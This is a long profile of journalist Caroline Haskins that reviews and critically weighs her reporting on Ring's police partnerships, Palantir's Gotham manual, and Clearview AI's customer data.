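# Caroline Haskins: her technology reporting from Motherboard and BuzzFeed News to Wired

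## Jobs, beats and recognition

Caroline Haskins is an American journalist who reports on surveillance technology and the companies that sell it, often to the police. She joined the magazine Wired as a business reporter in March 2025 and has covered Silicon Valley, surveillance and labour there.

### New York University and The Outline

Haskins graduated from New York University and started out on its student newspaper, Washington Square News. The paper's archive of her work, *Caroline Haskins, Investigative News Editor*, runs from February 2017 to February 2018. Over that year she went from contributing writer to investigative news editor. Most of the stories are campus news, such as bed bugs in a residence hall, but a few concern the information the university did or didn't keep about people. In September 2017 she reported that the university's email and its student records system sometimes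 outed transgender students, and in January 2018 that the university did not track suicides.

She was already writing for The Outline, an online magazine of culture and technology that has since closed, before her last story for the student paper. Her author page there, *Caroline Haskins*, lists 28 stories for July 2018 alone. Much of her work for the magazine covered climate change and space, usually in short pieces about new research. She wrote less about surveillance, but her stories covered face paint that defeats facial recognition, horoscope apps that collect birthdates, Uber's continuous checks on its drivers' criminal records, and Amazon's facial recognition tool, which had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to people under arrest.

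The last story on that page, The Outline's *Why some Baltimore residents are lobbying to bring back aerial surveillance* (30 August 2018), is the closest to what she did next. It covers Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company that flew camera planes over cities and used software to stitch the pictures into one running view of the streets. When someone called 911, analysts found the place and time of the crime in the footage, then tracked people and cars, which appeared as dots, forwards and backwards in time until they reached an address. Baltimore police had tried the system for 90 days in 2016 without telling residents, and dropped it after press reports revealed the trial that August.

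Haskins spoke to members of a group that wanted the surveillance planes back. The group had six core members, who distrusted the police as much as anyone in the city. They argued that the cameras would record officers too, and that people would appear only as dots, with no visible race. Haskins also reported the objection of Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He said that only so many people leave a given house at a given hour, so an analyst could soon identify a dot that leaves the same front door each morning and follow that person to church or to a doctor. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union added that a private company answers to whoever pays it, which here would be the police department rather than the neighbourhood.

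The evidence for the system was thin, and much of it came from the company selling it. Its founder, Ross McNutt, said the company had followed up 32 crimes in 314 hours of flight, and that two of them had gone to trial. The police had not disclosed how often the footage helped them make an arrest. McNutt also told Haskins that the police department, not his company, had insisted on secrecy. He may well have been right, but he was campaigning to bring the service back and had an obvious interest in saying so.

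### Motherboard and the use of public records

Haskins moved to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, as a staff writer around autumn 2018. The month is uncertain because Talking Biz News, which tracks jobs in business journalism, wrote only that she had been there for the past year as of October 2019.

Her job was still to cover technology in general. Vice's author page, *Caroline Haskins*, lists twelve of her stories from about August and September 2019. Half are about police and immigration authorities, their suppliers, or facial recognition. The rest include a review of counterfeit AirPods and a story on the closure of the cinema subscription service MoviePass. She also wrote regularly about TikTok, and on 11 October 2019 she published both a piece on Chinese censorship and a round-up of the week's best TikToks.

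The kind of evidence Haskins could show readers changed at Motherboard, where her two best-known stories relied on public records requests. These are formal demands, under US federal or state law, for documents held by a government body. The federal law is the Freedom of Information Act, or FOIA, and each state has its own statute for state and local bodies, though Americans often use "FOIA" for all of them. A reporter writes to the agency describing the records she wants. The agency searches its files, removes whatever the law lets it withhold, and releases the rest or refuses. A requester who thinks the refusal is wrong can usually appeal or sue.

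Public records laws do not generally apply to private companies, so a reporter cannot use them to make Amazon release its contracts. But when a company does business with a police department, the department has records of that business and must respond to requests for them. Techdirt's *Public Records Request Nets User's Manual For Palantir's Souped-Up Surveillance Software* makes this point about the data analysis company Palantir, noting that agencies must respond even when the documents describe a private vendor's product.

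In July 2019, Vice's *Revealed* published part of the manual for Palantir Gotham, software that lets police and other agencies search and link records from many databases, and described it as the product of a public records request. Haskins used the same method to obtain a memorandum of understanding, a signed agreement between the police of Lakeland, Florida, and Ring, Amazon's home camera company. According to Vice's *Amazon Requires Police to Shill Surveillance Cameras in Secret Agreement*, the document obliged the police to keep the terms of the programme confidential. This gave Haskins written evidence of the secrecy, which she had lacked in Baltimore, where she had only McNutt's word for who wanted it.

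Records have limits that affect all the later reporting Haskins based on them. A contract proves what the parties agreed to, but not whether they did it. A manual shows what software can do, but not how often officers use it that way. One town's agreement may differ from the next town's. Agencies also release only what they choose or are obliged to, which in the Palantir case was part of a manual.

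### Bylines, and a mistake about who published what

A byline, the line naming a story's authors, is the best public evidence of who reported a piece, because outlets tend to credit themselves in the text. Vice's story on the Ring agreement, for example, credits "Motherboard" with obtaining the document. Techdirt's *Amazon's Free Doorbell Cameras Only Cost Law Enforcement Agencies Their Dignity*, by contrast, credits "Caroline Haskins of Vice" with securing the contracts through records requests.

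When Haskins shares a byline, the credit belongs to everyone named. Readers cannot tell from a shared byline who found the documents, made the calls or wrote the draft, and editors and lawyers are seldom named.

The distinction corrects an error repeated as Haskins changed jobs. When she moved to Insider, Roush (2021), in *Insider hires BuzzFeed's Haskins to cover AI, surveillance tech*, wrote that she had broken news on Ring, Palantir and Clearview AI while at BuzzFeed. This is right for Clearview AI, whose facial recognition software matches a photo against billions of images copied from websites. But it is misleading for Ring and Palantir, because the Ring agreement and the Palantir manual both came out at Motherboard. Brazeal (2019), in *Once a Surveillance Secret, Palantir Manual Becomes Public*, credited the manual story to Haskins at Motherboard on 17 July 2019, three months before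 she started at BuzzFeed News.

The sentence reappeared almost unchanged in *Haskins departing Business Insider to freelance* (Roush, 2023) and *Wired hires Haskins as a business reporter* (Roush, 2025). Because Roush wrote all three notices and reused the wording, they count as one piece of evidence. The sentence isn't strictly false, since a reporter can break news about the same company at two employers, but it could mislead readers because her most-cited Ring and Palantir stories were not published at BuzzFeed.

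Haskins's regular Motherboard posts stopped on 11 October 2019, according to Vice's listing. But Motherboard published her three-part series "Watching Ourselves" on 3, 4 and 6 December, six weeks after she had been due to start at BuzzFeed News. The series covered Ring's origins, its efforts to win over the police and its effect on the suburbs. The most likely explanation for the timing is that she had done most of the work before she left Motherboard, though the publication dates don't confirm this.

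### BuzzFeed News and Insider

BuzzFeed News hired Haskins as its senior technology reporter, starting on 21 October 2019. According to Talking Biz News, she announced on Twitter that she would write about "surveillance, platforms, and all the specific ways capitalism and power affect our lives". She listed surveillance first, but as part of a wider subject, which is what companies and the state can do to people who have little say in the matter. Her description is also broad enough to include the labour reporting that later became part of her job.

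It is unclear whether BuzzFeed News had a formal surveillance team. Haskins's hiring notice gives her a title on the technology beat and mentions no such team. She certainly had colleagues on the subject, because BuzzFeed News also lists its investigation of Clearview AI's use by police departments and schools among Logan McDonald's stories. That is good evidence that reporters worked together on this story, but weak evidence that they belonged to a permanent team.

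She stayed for a little under two years. Insider (now Business Insider again) hired her from 16 August 2021 to cover artificial intelligence and surveillance technology from New York. This was the first time an employer's announcement listed surveillance technology as part of her beat. By the time she left, she had two titles, senior tech reporter and research editor. Roush's notice of her departure does not date the second title, so it is unclear how much of her time there she spent on editing and research and how much on her own stories.

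### Freelancing, the Omidyar residency and Wired

Roush reported on 18 December 2023 that Haskins was leaving to freelance. Over the next year she wrote for outlets including The Guardian, Rolling Stone and Wired, whose staff she later joined.

In December 2024 Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on how society governs technology, named Haskins as one of three new Reporters in Residence, alongside Garrison Lovely and Tekendra Parmar (Omidyar Network, 2024). The residency, for freelance journalists, was to last six months from January 2025 and provide a monthly stipend, travel costs and introductions to the organisation's partners.

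Haskins's announced subjects were government surveillance, harms from consumer technology, and the "network state". She had covered the first two since Motherboard, where her reporting on Ring involved both because its consumer cameras supplied footage to the police. The network state was a newer subject. The investor Balaji Srinivasan popularised the term for an online community that organises itself, raises money, acquires land and eventually seeks recognition as a country. It is a natural next step for a reporter on technology companies and public power, since its supporters want to build new governments instead of selling to existing ones.

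Omidyar Network is a philanthropy with views on technology policy, so its funding raises a fair question about the residents' independence. By its own account, it promised them full editorial control. The promise was clear and would have allowed stories that contradicted the funder's views. Any influence more likely came through its choice of residents. It wanted reporting on technology rules, market concentration and worker power, and it picked people who already wrote about those subjects.

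Haskins started at Wired on 10 March 2025, in the third month of the six-month residency programme. Omidyar Network (2025) counted her among its previous residents that July but didn't say when her term ended, so she may have served all six months or left early.

Some biographies do not reflect her move to Wired. The Intercept's *Caroline Haskins* describes her as a freelance reporter, and so does Omidyar Network's *Caroline Haskins*, an undated profile that probably predates the Wired job because it repeats the text of the December 2024 announcement. WNYC's *Caroline Haskins* is better evidence because it is tied to a dated broadcast. It lists her as a business reporter at Wired, and she appeared on the New York public radio station on 6 June 2025 to discuss Palantir's work for the Trump administration.

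### Recognition

No journalism prize or finalist place can be confirmed for Haskins or for the BuzzFeed News team behind the Clearview AI stories. The notices of her job moves mention none. Omidyar Network's 2024 announcement gives only her subjects and employers, although it notes that another resident, Parmar, had been a finalist in the Online Journalism Awards and longlisted for a One World Media Award. This weakly suggests that Haskins had no similar honours, but a short biography can leave things out.

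Haskins had no share in the major prizes that other BuzzFeed News journalists won in these years. Megha Rajagopalan, Alison Killing and Christo Buschek won the 2021 Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting for stories that used satellite images and interviews with former prisoners to identify the buildings where China was detaining Muslims on a vast scale. Davey Alba, who worked as a senior technology reporter at BuzzFeed News, won a Livingston Award and a Mirror Award in 2019 for a feature on Facebook's part in the Philippine drug war.

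## Motherboard: police records on Ring and Palantir

Haskins's first evidence about Ring came from Neighbors, an app where residents share camera footage and reports of suspected crime, rather than from a public records request. Vice's *Amazon’s Home Security Company Is Turning Everyone Into Cops*, from February 2019, reviewed posts on the app. Ring had launched Neighbors in May 2018, soon after Amazon bought the company. The app was free and open to the public, so a reporter could see what its users saw.

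### The Neighbors review

Motherboard gave the app Vice's office in Williamsburg, Brooklyn, as its home address and kept the default five-mile radius, which covered lower Manhattan, most of Brooklyn, and parts of Queens and Hoboken. Haskins reviewed more than 100 posts from 6 December 2018 to 5 February 2019. Most of the people users reported as "suspicious" were people of color, and 75 percent of the posts labelled "crime" were about stolen packages.

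Some individual posts are more convincing than the totals. One video showed six young people of color, a few with backpacks, walking up a stairwell. The user who posted it called them gang members, and commenters suggested, without evidence, that they were going to smoke crack. Ring took the video down after Motherboard asked about it. Motherboard also asked whether Ring moderated the app or checked posts for racism, and a spokesperson replied by describing the app's purpose.

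The review was weak as a measurement. It covered one part of one city, over a period that included Christmas, when there are more packages to steal. Haskins described no way of determining race other than looking at the footage. She also had no comparison group. Many people in this part of New York are people of color, so they could make up most of the "suspicious" people even if users reported passers-by at random. She didn't say how many posts carried that label or how large the majority was. The review found racist posts on the app, but it could not show how much more often users reported people of color than white people doing the same things.

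Two later Motherboard articles, *Amazon Told Police It Has Partnered With 200 Law Enforcement Agencies* and *Amazon Is Using Prime Day to Lock People into a Giant Surveillance Network*, overstated the review's scope by describing it as covering every post for three months. The original dates span two months, and the original article did not claim to cover every post.

A larger academic study, *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell* (2022), later mapped public Neighbors posts across the continental United States and used Los Angeles as a case study. It found that users framed the people in their videos as criminal and suspicious, and that a neighbourhood's racial make-up had a significant effect on how often its residents posted. It also found "some evidence" that residents of white neighbourhoods bordering non-white ones used the app to keep people out. These findings support Haskins's general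 point, though the study did not repeat her count.

### The Lakeland agreement

Haskins found the Lakeland agreement while looking into reports that police were working with Amazon to catch thieves by leaving dummy packages with GPS trackers on doorsteps. On 23 December 2018 she filed *Ring, Amazon, Lakeland* (2018) through MuckRock, a website that sends and publishes records requests. She asked for a long list of documents, including any memorandum of understanding.

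The Lakeland police found more than 500 emails and estimated that reviewing them would cost $120, then $240. Haskins asked them to reconsider the fee, and they refused. Their public information officer suggested narrowing the search to emails from Ring, then sent her the files. The emails she published are therefore probably only part of a larger set.

The department and Ring had signed the memorandum on 13 December 2018, ten days before her request. According to Vice, Ring agreed to donate 15 doorbell cameras and give the police free use of its Law Enforcement Neighborhood Portal. The portal was a map of the town's Ring cameras that hid exact addresses and let officers ask owners for footage. In return, the police had to keep the terms confidential, encourage residents to use the app, and agree on any press release with Ring.

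The police could also earn more cameras to give to residents, through a $10 credit for each download of Neighbors that resulted from the partnership. A Ring doorbell cost $130 on Amazon, so one camera took 13 downloads. At that price, the first 15 cameras were worth $1,950. The department received no cash, but the credit gave it a reason to promote a private company's app.

Much of the coverage stressed, accurately, that police could request footage without a warrant, but police have never needed a warrant to ask someone for a video, and the owner could say no. An officer in Edgewood, Washington, made this point in an email that Haskins later obtained, arguing that the portal only sped up going door to door. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told her that refusing a police officer is hard in practice, and harder for someone who is young, alone or a person of color. Both points are fair. The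 portal gave police no new legal power, but it let them ask many more people for footage.

A Ring spokesperson told Motherboard that the partnerships opened communication between residents and the police and made neighbourhoods safer. Ring also said that departments did not have to fill the five roles it had set out for officers, including press coordinator and social media coordinator. But a Ring employee had written in an email to the Lakeland police that the company would "need" them filled.

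The Lakeland police did not comment before publication. On 29 July 2019 Motherboard added an update in which the department said it had given out none of the 15 cameras that had arrived in March and had returned them. Fox 13's *Lakeland PD clarifies relationship with Ring after 'Vice' story* carried a fuller answer from the police chief, Ruben Garcia, whose predecessor had signed the agreement. "We are not in the business of selling products," he said. The department used Neighbors but said it had told nobody else to download it, and the station described the programme as non-binding.

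In Lakeland, at least, the police seem not to have done much of what they had agreed to. The department had an obvious reason to play down the deal once it was public, but if the cameras did go back in March, four months before the story, bad publicity can't have prompted the return.

### How many police partners Ring had

Ring would not say how many police departments had signed up. Haskins's first figure, at least 200, came from an email she obtained through a records request. The police chief of Waynesboro, Virginia, had taken notes by hand during a Ring webinar on 9 April 2019 and emailed himself a typed version a week later. The figure was one listener's note of what a company representative had said, and it was more than three months old when Motherboard published it. It was still far higher than the 31 agencies on a map that the campaign group Fight for the Future had just released.

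In August, Vice reported a better-documented count. Shreyas Gandlur, a student at the University of Illinois, had mapped at least 231 departments, each with a link to a public announcement. Readers could check his figure, though it left out unannounced partnerships.

On 28 August 2019, Ring said in a blog post that 405 agencies were using its portal (Kelleher, 2019, *Amazon’s Ring Partners With 400 Police Forces*). The Washington Post reported 401 the same day, a figure it got from Ring. Gizmodo noted that 405 was over a hundred more than reporters and researchers had found from public sources. Ring had also refused to give the number to Gizmodo and CNET, so Haskins shares the credit for the pressure on the company. In her Vice report that day, she listed what Ring still would not disclose, including how many cities had discount agreements and whether it was seeking federal partners.

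Departments kept joining despite the publicity. Haskins reported more than 600 partnerships that December, and Calacci, in *Corporate surveillance of the commons + Amazon Ring*, gave over 1,400 for August 2020. Tom's Guide's *Ring lets users share video with 2,000 police, fire departments* later put the total at about 2,000, which included fire departments. These totals are a poor measure of how many people the network covered, because a village force counts the same as a large city's. The New York and Los Angeles police departments were not among the 2,000.

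### The December 2019 series

For "Watching Ourselves", Haskins had tens of thousands of pages of records from more than 90 cities. Vice's *‘FUCK CRIME’*, the second part, reported that every partnership document Motherboard reviewed gave Ring the right to approve the police's public statements about the company. It also stated that every department had to keep its agreement secret. The records could not prove that claim about every department, since they covered roughly 15 percent of Ring's partners and were not a random sample.

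The emails showed what some departments actually did, which the Lakeland records had not. In September 2018 a Ring representative told the police in Green Bay, Wisconsin, that their 273 app downloads put them second among all departments. An officer asked how many they needed to come first. Police in Chandler, Arizona, asked three of Ring's competitors for a discount for residents. One offered 15 percent off and the other two didn't reply. Ring offered 25 free cameras, and Chandler signed with Ring and agreed to promote it.

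Ring also courted individual officers. At a police chiefs' conference in 2018, it threw a party that had an open bar and featured the retired basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, and it gave free doorbells to guests who had replied to the invitation. An officer in Haverhill, Massachusetts, wrote to ask why his deputy chief had been offered a doorbell and his chief had not. "What does the chief want," Ring's representative answered. "I'll send it." Haskins had requested the department's records on 30 August 2019 in *Ring partnership, Haverhill*.

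Some officers had doubts. A commander in Waynesboro asked whether his department would be liable for sharing a video of someone doing nothing illegal, such as a Jehovah's Witness leaving a brochure. His chief replied that Ring controlled what appeared on the app.

One passage overstated the evidence with the claim that if an owner refused to hand over footage, "all police need to do is reach out to Ring". It relied on a memo in which police in Pomona, California, instructed officers to ask Ring to preserve the video. Preserving a video stops its deletion while police seek a warrant, but doesn't give them the video.

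In some places the police wanted more surveillance than Ring did. The third part of Vice's series described discount programmes in which a city paid Ring up to $100,000 and the company matched the money. Police in Redondo Beach, California, inspected the fronts of applicants' homes to see which had the best views for criminal investigations. They also planned a larger discount for people who offered to film their neighbours' property as well as their own. Techdirt's *Cops Offered Deeper Discounts On Ring Cameras* (2019) took its headline from that finding and credited Haskins's records requests. When officials in Peoria, Illinois, asked Ring about a register of camera owners, a company lawyer said Ring would not subsidise cameras for one. Peoria's police had launched their own register two weeks earlier without Ring's help.

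Ring answered some questions by email for the series, but socalTECH's *VICE Digs Into Ring* (2019) noted that Vice apparently did not interview the company or its founder, Jamie Siminoff. The series therefore has much more on how Ring sold itself to the police than on why its executives chose to do so.

### Reactions, and police requests since 2019

Civil liberties groups quickly drew on the documents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) credited Motherboard, Gizmodo and CNET for much of what the public knew about the partnerships, and Privacy International's *One Ring to watch them all* cited Motherboard on the Lakeland contract. Fight for the Future started a petition against the partnerships, and 36 civil rights groups called in October 2019 for an end to them and for a congressional investigation. The Monitoring Association, a home security trade group, also said that reports of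 the promotional deals troubled it, according to a story listed on Vice's author page for Haskins.

Senator Ed Markey sent Ring questions in August 2019 about its data and its police partnerships. Five senators wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, that November about data security. Several outlets were covering Ring by then, so the letters can't be attributed to Haskins's stories alone.

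Ring ended its feature for police video requests in 2024. Slashdot's *Ring Restores Police Video Access* reported that the feature returned in 2025, after Siminoff rejoined the company, through a partnership with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. In December 2019, Haskins had published emails about a possible deal between Ring and Axon, and Axon would not comment at the time. Tom's Guide's *Ring backtracks, lets cops once again request video from your doorbell* mentioned Motherboard's 2019 reporting that Ring coached police on getting footage without a warrant.

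Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) covered a second Ring partnership, with Flock Safety, which sells licence plate cameras to police. Amazon cancelled it in February 2026 after a public backlash, partly over a Super Bowl advertisement for a Ring feature called Search Party, according to Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*. The partnership with Axon remained. Ring had also added facial recognition, which its spokesperson had declined to rule out in 2019 when Haskins asked about a company patent.

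The change that could limit police access the most came later in 2026. TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026) reported in August that Ring was starting to encrypt footage by default, with keys that change every five minutes. Owners hold the keys through their accounts and Ring keeps them for only 24 hours, so after that the company should have little to hand over. Fight for the Future, which had campaigned against Ring since 2019, called the change a victory. Owners can still give their footage to the police, and departments are still joining Neighbors. Raflik's *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform* (2026) reported that one in Wisconsin had joined in August.

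### The Palantir manual

Like the Lakeland story that soon followed, Haskins's Palantir stories of July 2019 began with a police department's files. Records from the Palo Alto police indicated that Palantir would supply the technology for sharing data through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center. The center is a fusion center, which pools intelligence from local, state and federal agencies and some private bodies. The Intercept (2020) listed social media monitoring and help with breaking into locked phones among its services to local police.

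On 15 April 2019 Haskins sent the center a request, *Palantir, NCRIC (Northern California Regional Intelligence Center)* (2019). She asked for software, training material, contracts, audits and every email since 2012 that mentioned Palantir. The center released some files in two batches and withheld the rest under a state exemption for police investigation and intelligence records.

The files included a user manual for Palantir Gotham. Vice reported that eight of its pages were undated and 21 were copyrighted 2016, so parts of it were at least three years old. In one of the manual's gaps, the page numbers jump from 9 to 11, although the text refers users to page 10 for instructions on generating a report on a person.

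To search for a person, an officer must first enter a purpose, such as a case number or a suspect's name. The officer then enters a name or part of one. "Sam*", for example, finds Sam, Samuel and Samantha. In the manual's example, the results are records of crimes, citations and arrests from the Los Angeles police and sheriff's departments. The officer moves the relevant ones onto a chart and looks for details they share, such as a date of birth or a driver's licence number. If enough details match, a command called Resolve merges the records into one. Another, SearchAround, then brings up the people, vehicles and events linked to it.

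A licence plate search works in much the same way. It finds the crimes, arrests, citations and police stops in which a vehicle appears, and officers can then use SearchAround to find people linked to the vehicle. A separate tool searches photographs from automatic plate readers within a chosen distance of an address, and prompts the officer for a case number so that the search can be audited. Merging records depends on the officer's judgement. The manual says records that share a name, birth date and licence number "probably" belong to the same person, and a wrong merge would attach one person's history to somebody else.

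Haskins overstated Gotham's reach when she wrote that it gave police "nearly omniscient knowledge" of a suspect. Her article did include the necessary qualification that police could find bank accounts, family relationships and other details only if the information was in the agency's database. The software links records that an agency already holds or can reach. Plate readers record a car only where there is a reader, so they can't give the "complete account" of someone's driving that the article described. The Los Angeles examples don't show what the northern California center could search. The headline used the phrase "top-secret" for the manual, but its pages are marked "Confidential & Proprietary", which is a company's label and not a government classification.

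Vice's companion story, *300 Californian Cities Secretly Have Access to Palantir*, reported that, according to payment records, police in about 300 cities, home to some 7.9 million people, had access to Gotham through the center from January 2012 to March 2017. The access was indirect. A local department asked for help with a case, and one of the center's agents ran the search and passed on the results. The departments did not have to tell the public about the arrangement, and could have truthfully told residents that they had no contract with Palantir.

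Palantir did not respond to questions about the manual. For the companion story, the center told Haskins that its Palantir contract would expire in 2019 and that it would switch to another company, SAS. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the center's licence let it keep using the software indefinitely.

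## BuzzFeed News: testing Clearview AI's customer data

The New York Times, not BuzzFeed News, exposed Clearview AI. On 18 January 2020, Kashmir Hill's *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (2020) described an app that let police search more than three billion images for a face. MuckRock and the transparency group Open the Government had also been collecting police records on the company. An Atlanta record from August 2019 put the number of agencies using Clearview at about 200. Clearview told Hill it had more than 600 but "declined to provide a list", a passage Schneier (2020) quoted in *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition*.

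Haskins and her colleagues obtained a list the next month. She worked most often with Ryan Mac, a senior technology reporter in San Francisco. Logan McDonald's BuzzFeed News author page lists 13 Clearview stories, from the first in January 2020 to the searchable database of April 2021. Brianna Sacks, a reporter in Los Angeles, joined them later.

McDonald's part in the data work is unclear. BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*, the page with the database, credits all four. It gives McDonald's title as "Tech News Working Group Lead" and lists the other three as reporters. McDonald is also credited on a story about BuzzFeed's analysis of Clearview's iPhone app, which found that the company was breaking Apple's distribution rules. Both credits are consistent with technical work, but neither shows who cleaned or analysed the customer data.

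### Arrests in New York

The team's first story came out within days of Hill's. It was more than a follow-up, because BuzzFeed News had obtained one of the story's main documents, a marketing email, through a records request the month before.

The email went to police in all 50 states in November 2019, with the subject line "How a Terrorism Suspect Was Instantly Identified With Clearview". The suspect was accused of leaving rice cookers, which looked like bombs, in a New York subway station that August. New York police told BuzzFeed News that they had found him with their own system, which compared a still from surveillance video with arrest photos. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, then said "multiple agencies" had used his software to identify the man. After the state police and the transport authority also denied involvement, he said it was a federal agency but didn't name it.

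Clearview also took credit for arrests for an assault outside a Brooklyn bar and a groping on the subway. Ton-That said the company had run the published photos through an early version of its system and sent the results to a police tip line without mentioning Clearview. The police said they had not used Clearview to identify either man. The Brooklyn suspect had turned himself in. In the subway case, the founder of the Guardian Angels, a volunteer anti-crime group, said its tip came from an acquaintance of the suspect.

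Clearview may well have sent those tips, but that doesn't show they led to the arrests. One of its own advertisements, an email from October 2019, was more damaging. It paired the Brooklyn suspect's picture with a "possible match" from an Argentine LinkedIn page, but the name was not that of the man who had turned himself in.

The police denials also call for caution. The department said it had "no institutional relationship" with Clearview, while Ton-That said the police had been trying out the software for months. The customer logs later showed more than 11,000 searches by New York officers, which supports his account. But the police account of the rice cooker case is still the better evidence, because the police explained how they had found the man and Clearview offered nothing a reporter could check.

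### The accuracy test

In *The ACLU slammed a facial recognition company that scrapes photos*, published on 10 February, Haskins, Mac and McDonald (2020) examined Clearview's claim to be "100% accurate". They used a records request to obtain their source, a report that Clearview had given to the North Miami police.

According to Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn's *Accuracy Test Report* (2019), Clearview's test used the "same basic methodology" as a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU had used Amazon's software to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and got 28 false matches. Clearview's panel ran headshots of 834 legislators from Congress, California and Texas against the company's 2.8 billion images. The three panellists looked at the two top-ranked results for each person and found no mistakes.

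The tests measured different things. The ACLU tested how often software would match a face to a stranger's. Clearview's test used legislators, whose portraits are all over the web, so its database almost certainly contained the right person. Jacob Snow, an ACLU lawyer, asked what would happen when police searched for someone who wasn't in the database, which the test could not show. The test also used clear headshots, which police seldom have of a suspect.

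Ton-That replied that Clearview had passed a harder test, with a database over 100,000 times larger. He was right that a larger database makes the test harder, because it contains more lookalikes. But the panel checked only the top two results per person, so it would have missed lookalikes ranked lower. In its report, the panel also fairly criticized the ACLU for leaving Amazon's software at its default confidence setting of 80 percent when Amazon recommended 95 percent for police work.

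BuzzFeed News reported that none of the panellists appeared to have expertise in facial recognition. Jonathan Lippman, a former chief judge of New York, said Clearview cofounder Richard Schwartz, whom he had known for years, introduced him to the company. Nicholas Cassimatis, who had worked in artificial intelligence for 20 years, met Ton-That through a mutual friend. Both said they were unpaid.

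The ACLU also attacked the test in *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn’t Make Your Face Surveillance Product Any Less Dystopian*, and complained to the company. Clearview took the group's name off its website on 28 January, almost two weeks before the BuzzFeed story, so the ACLU deserves the credit for the removal.

BuzzFeed News later published a small test that came closer to Snow's question. In early 2020 a source with access to the app ran more than 30 searches for the reporters, some of them on computer-generated faces, which have no correct match. Clearview returned real people for two of these faces, a woman and a girl of color, and made no false matches for the artificial white faces. The test showed that the software could make false matches, but it used far too few faces to compare error rates by race.

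### The customer logs

On 27 February 2020 the team published *Clearview’s Facial Recognition App Has Been Used By The Justice Department* in BuzzFeed News. An unnamed source, who feared retribution, had supplied internal logs covering about 2,900 institutions. The logs included details such as each institution's number of searches and the date of its last one. The reporters kept only organisations with at least one account and one search, which left 2,228 in 27 countries, with nearly 500,000 searches in total.

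The logs listed more than 200 companies, although Ton-That had said on television that month that the app was "strictly for law enforcement". Macy's, a paying customer, had run more than 6,000 searches, and Kohl's had run more than 2,000 from 11 accounts. The logs also listed two American high schools, a research centre in Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund.

Most of these organisations were on free trials, which usually lasted 30 days, and some did not know that their staff had signed up. Southern Methodist University in Texas first said its campus police did not use the software, then admitted after several more questions that an employee had held a test account.

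The story called organisations "clients" too freely. Bank of America said it had never been one, but the logs attributed more than 1,900 searches to it. Both could be true, since an employee can run searches on a trial that the bank never paid for. The story also placed the Secret Service in the Justice Department, when it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. BuzzFeed News said it had authenticated the logs but did not explain how.

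Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, replied that there were "numerous inaccuracies in this illegally obtained information". He did not specify any and said a federal investigation prevented him from commenting further. The day before, Clearview had told the Daily Beast that an intruder had gained access to its customer list. The ACLU (2020) noted that BuzzFeed's list had reportedly come through a security flaw, and called it a nightmare only "if confirmed".

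Ekeland's two charges are in tension. If someone stole the information from Clearview, it was probably genuine. He was right that it contained errors, as BuzzFeed News later found misspelled names and agencies listed in the wrong state. But these were mistakes in a real customer list and give no reason to think that someone made it up.

Ton-That also called the information "flawed" in March 2020, without giving examples. But when asked about the data a year later, the company neither confirmed nor disputed their authenticity. By then Ton-That was claiming that 3,100 law enforcement agencies had used the software, far more than BuzzFeed had counted. He had reason to give a high number, and his figure covered another year, but his claim makes it hard to argue that the logs greatly exaggerated Clearview's reach.

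### The database of 1,803 agencies

Mac, Haskins and colleagues returned to the subject on 6 April 2021 in *Surveillance Nation*, with a searchable table of 1,803 US public agencies. People at these agencies had run almost 340,000 Clearview AI searches.

These totals are lower than those of February 2020, mainly because the table covered only US bodies funded by taxpayers, while the earlier figures included companies and foreign organisations. Both sets of data ended in February 2020 and gave very similar figures for individual agencies, such as almost 7,500 searches by Customs and Border Protection, so the reporters were probably working from the same logs.

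The published figures explain only part of the gap. The first list had 425 more organisations, including more than 200 companies and 88 foreign public bodies, and about 160,000 more searches. The foreign bodies ran nearly 14,000 of those searches, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* (2021). An entry for "Clearview Test Users", which BuzzFeed News had reported in March 2020, had more than 30,000 searches, though it is unclear whether the first total included them. Companies presumably ran most of the rest, but BuzzFeed did not publish a breakdown.

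The team corrected the names and locations on the list where they could, and removed any organisation whose existence they could not confirm. They filed more than 140 public records requests, which produced Clearview's emails and marketing material. They also asked every agency in the table whether it had used the software and whether a search had led to an arrest.

The records showed that Clearview reached so many people by offering free trials to individual officers, whom it told to "run wild". Until March 2020, officers could sign up without a superior's approval. In November 2019 the company emailed the police in Lakeland, Florida, promising a trial with "no strings attached". Haskins had published the department's agreement with Ring that summer. Emails like these prove that Clearview made the offer, but only the logs and the agencies could show who accepted it.

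BuzzFeed News reported that 337 agencies confirmed that employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not respond. According to ID Tech Wire's *Searchable List Documents US Government Agencies That Have Used Clearview AI* (2021), another 97 replied without confirming or denying it. Agencies confirmed about 19 percent of the list, but most never answered, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the list was correct. Of the 547 agencies that gave a definite answer, 62 percent said yes.

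Sixty-nine agencies first denied using Clearview AI and later found that they had. The four groups of replies already add up to 1,803, so these 69 are presumably among the 337 that confirmed use. If so, 279 agencies initially denied use, and at least 69 of them, about a quarter, were wrong.

In Chula Vista, California, a police captain insisted that officers couldn't sign up for Clearview on their own. He then discovered that a few had done so and used it to investigate threats against schools. The police in Tacoma, Washington, also denied using Clearview before finding that one officer had run nearly 800 searches. Unless a department has asked its staff, a press officer's denial is weak evidence, because any officer could open an account. Some of the remaining 210 denials may still be correct, and BuzzFeed News warned readers that an agency's inclusion in the table did not prove it had used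 the tool.

The search counts measure how widely people tried Clearview, but not how many investigations it affected. A "search" could be a demonstration at a trade show or an officer looking up a colleague. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, had tried the app on his own photos and got no matches.

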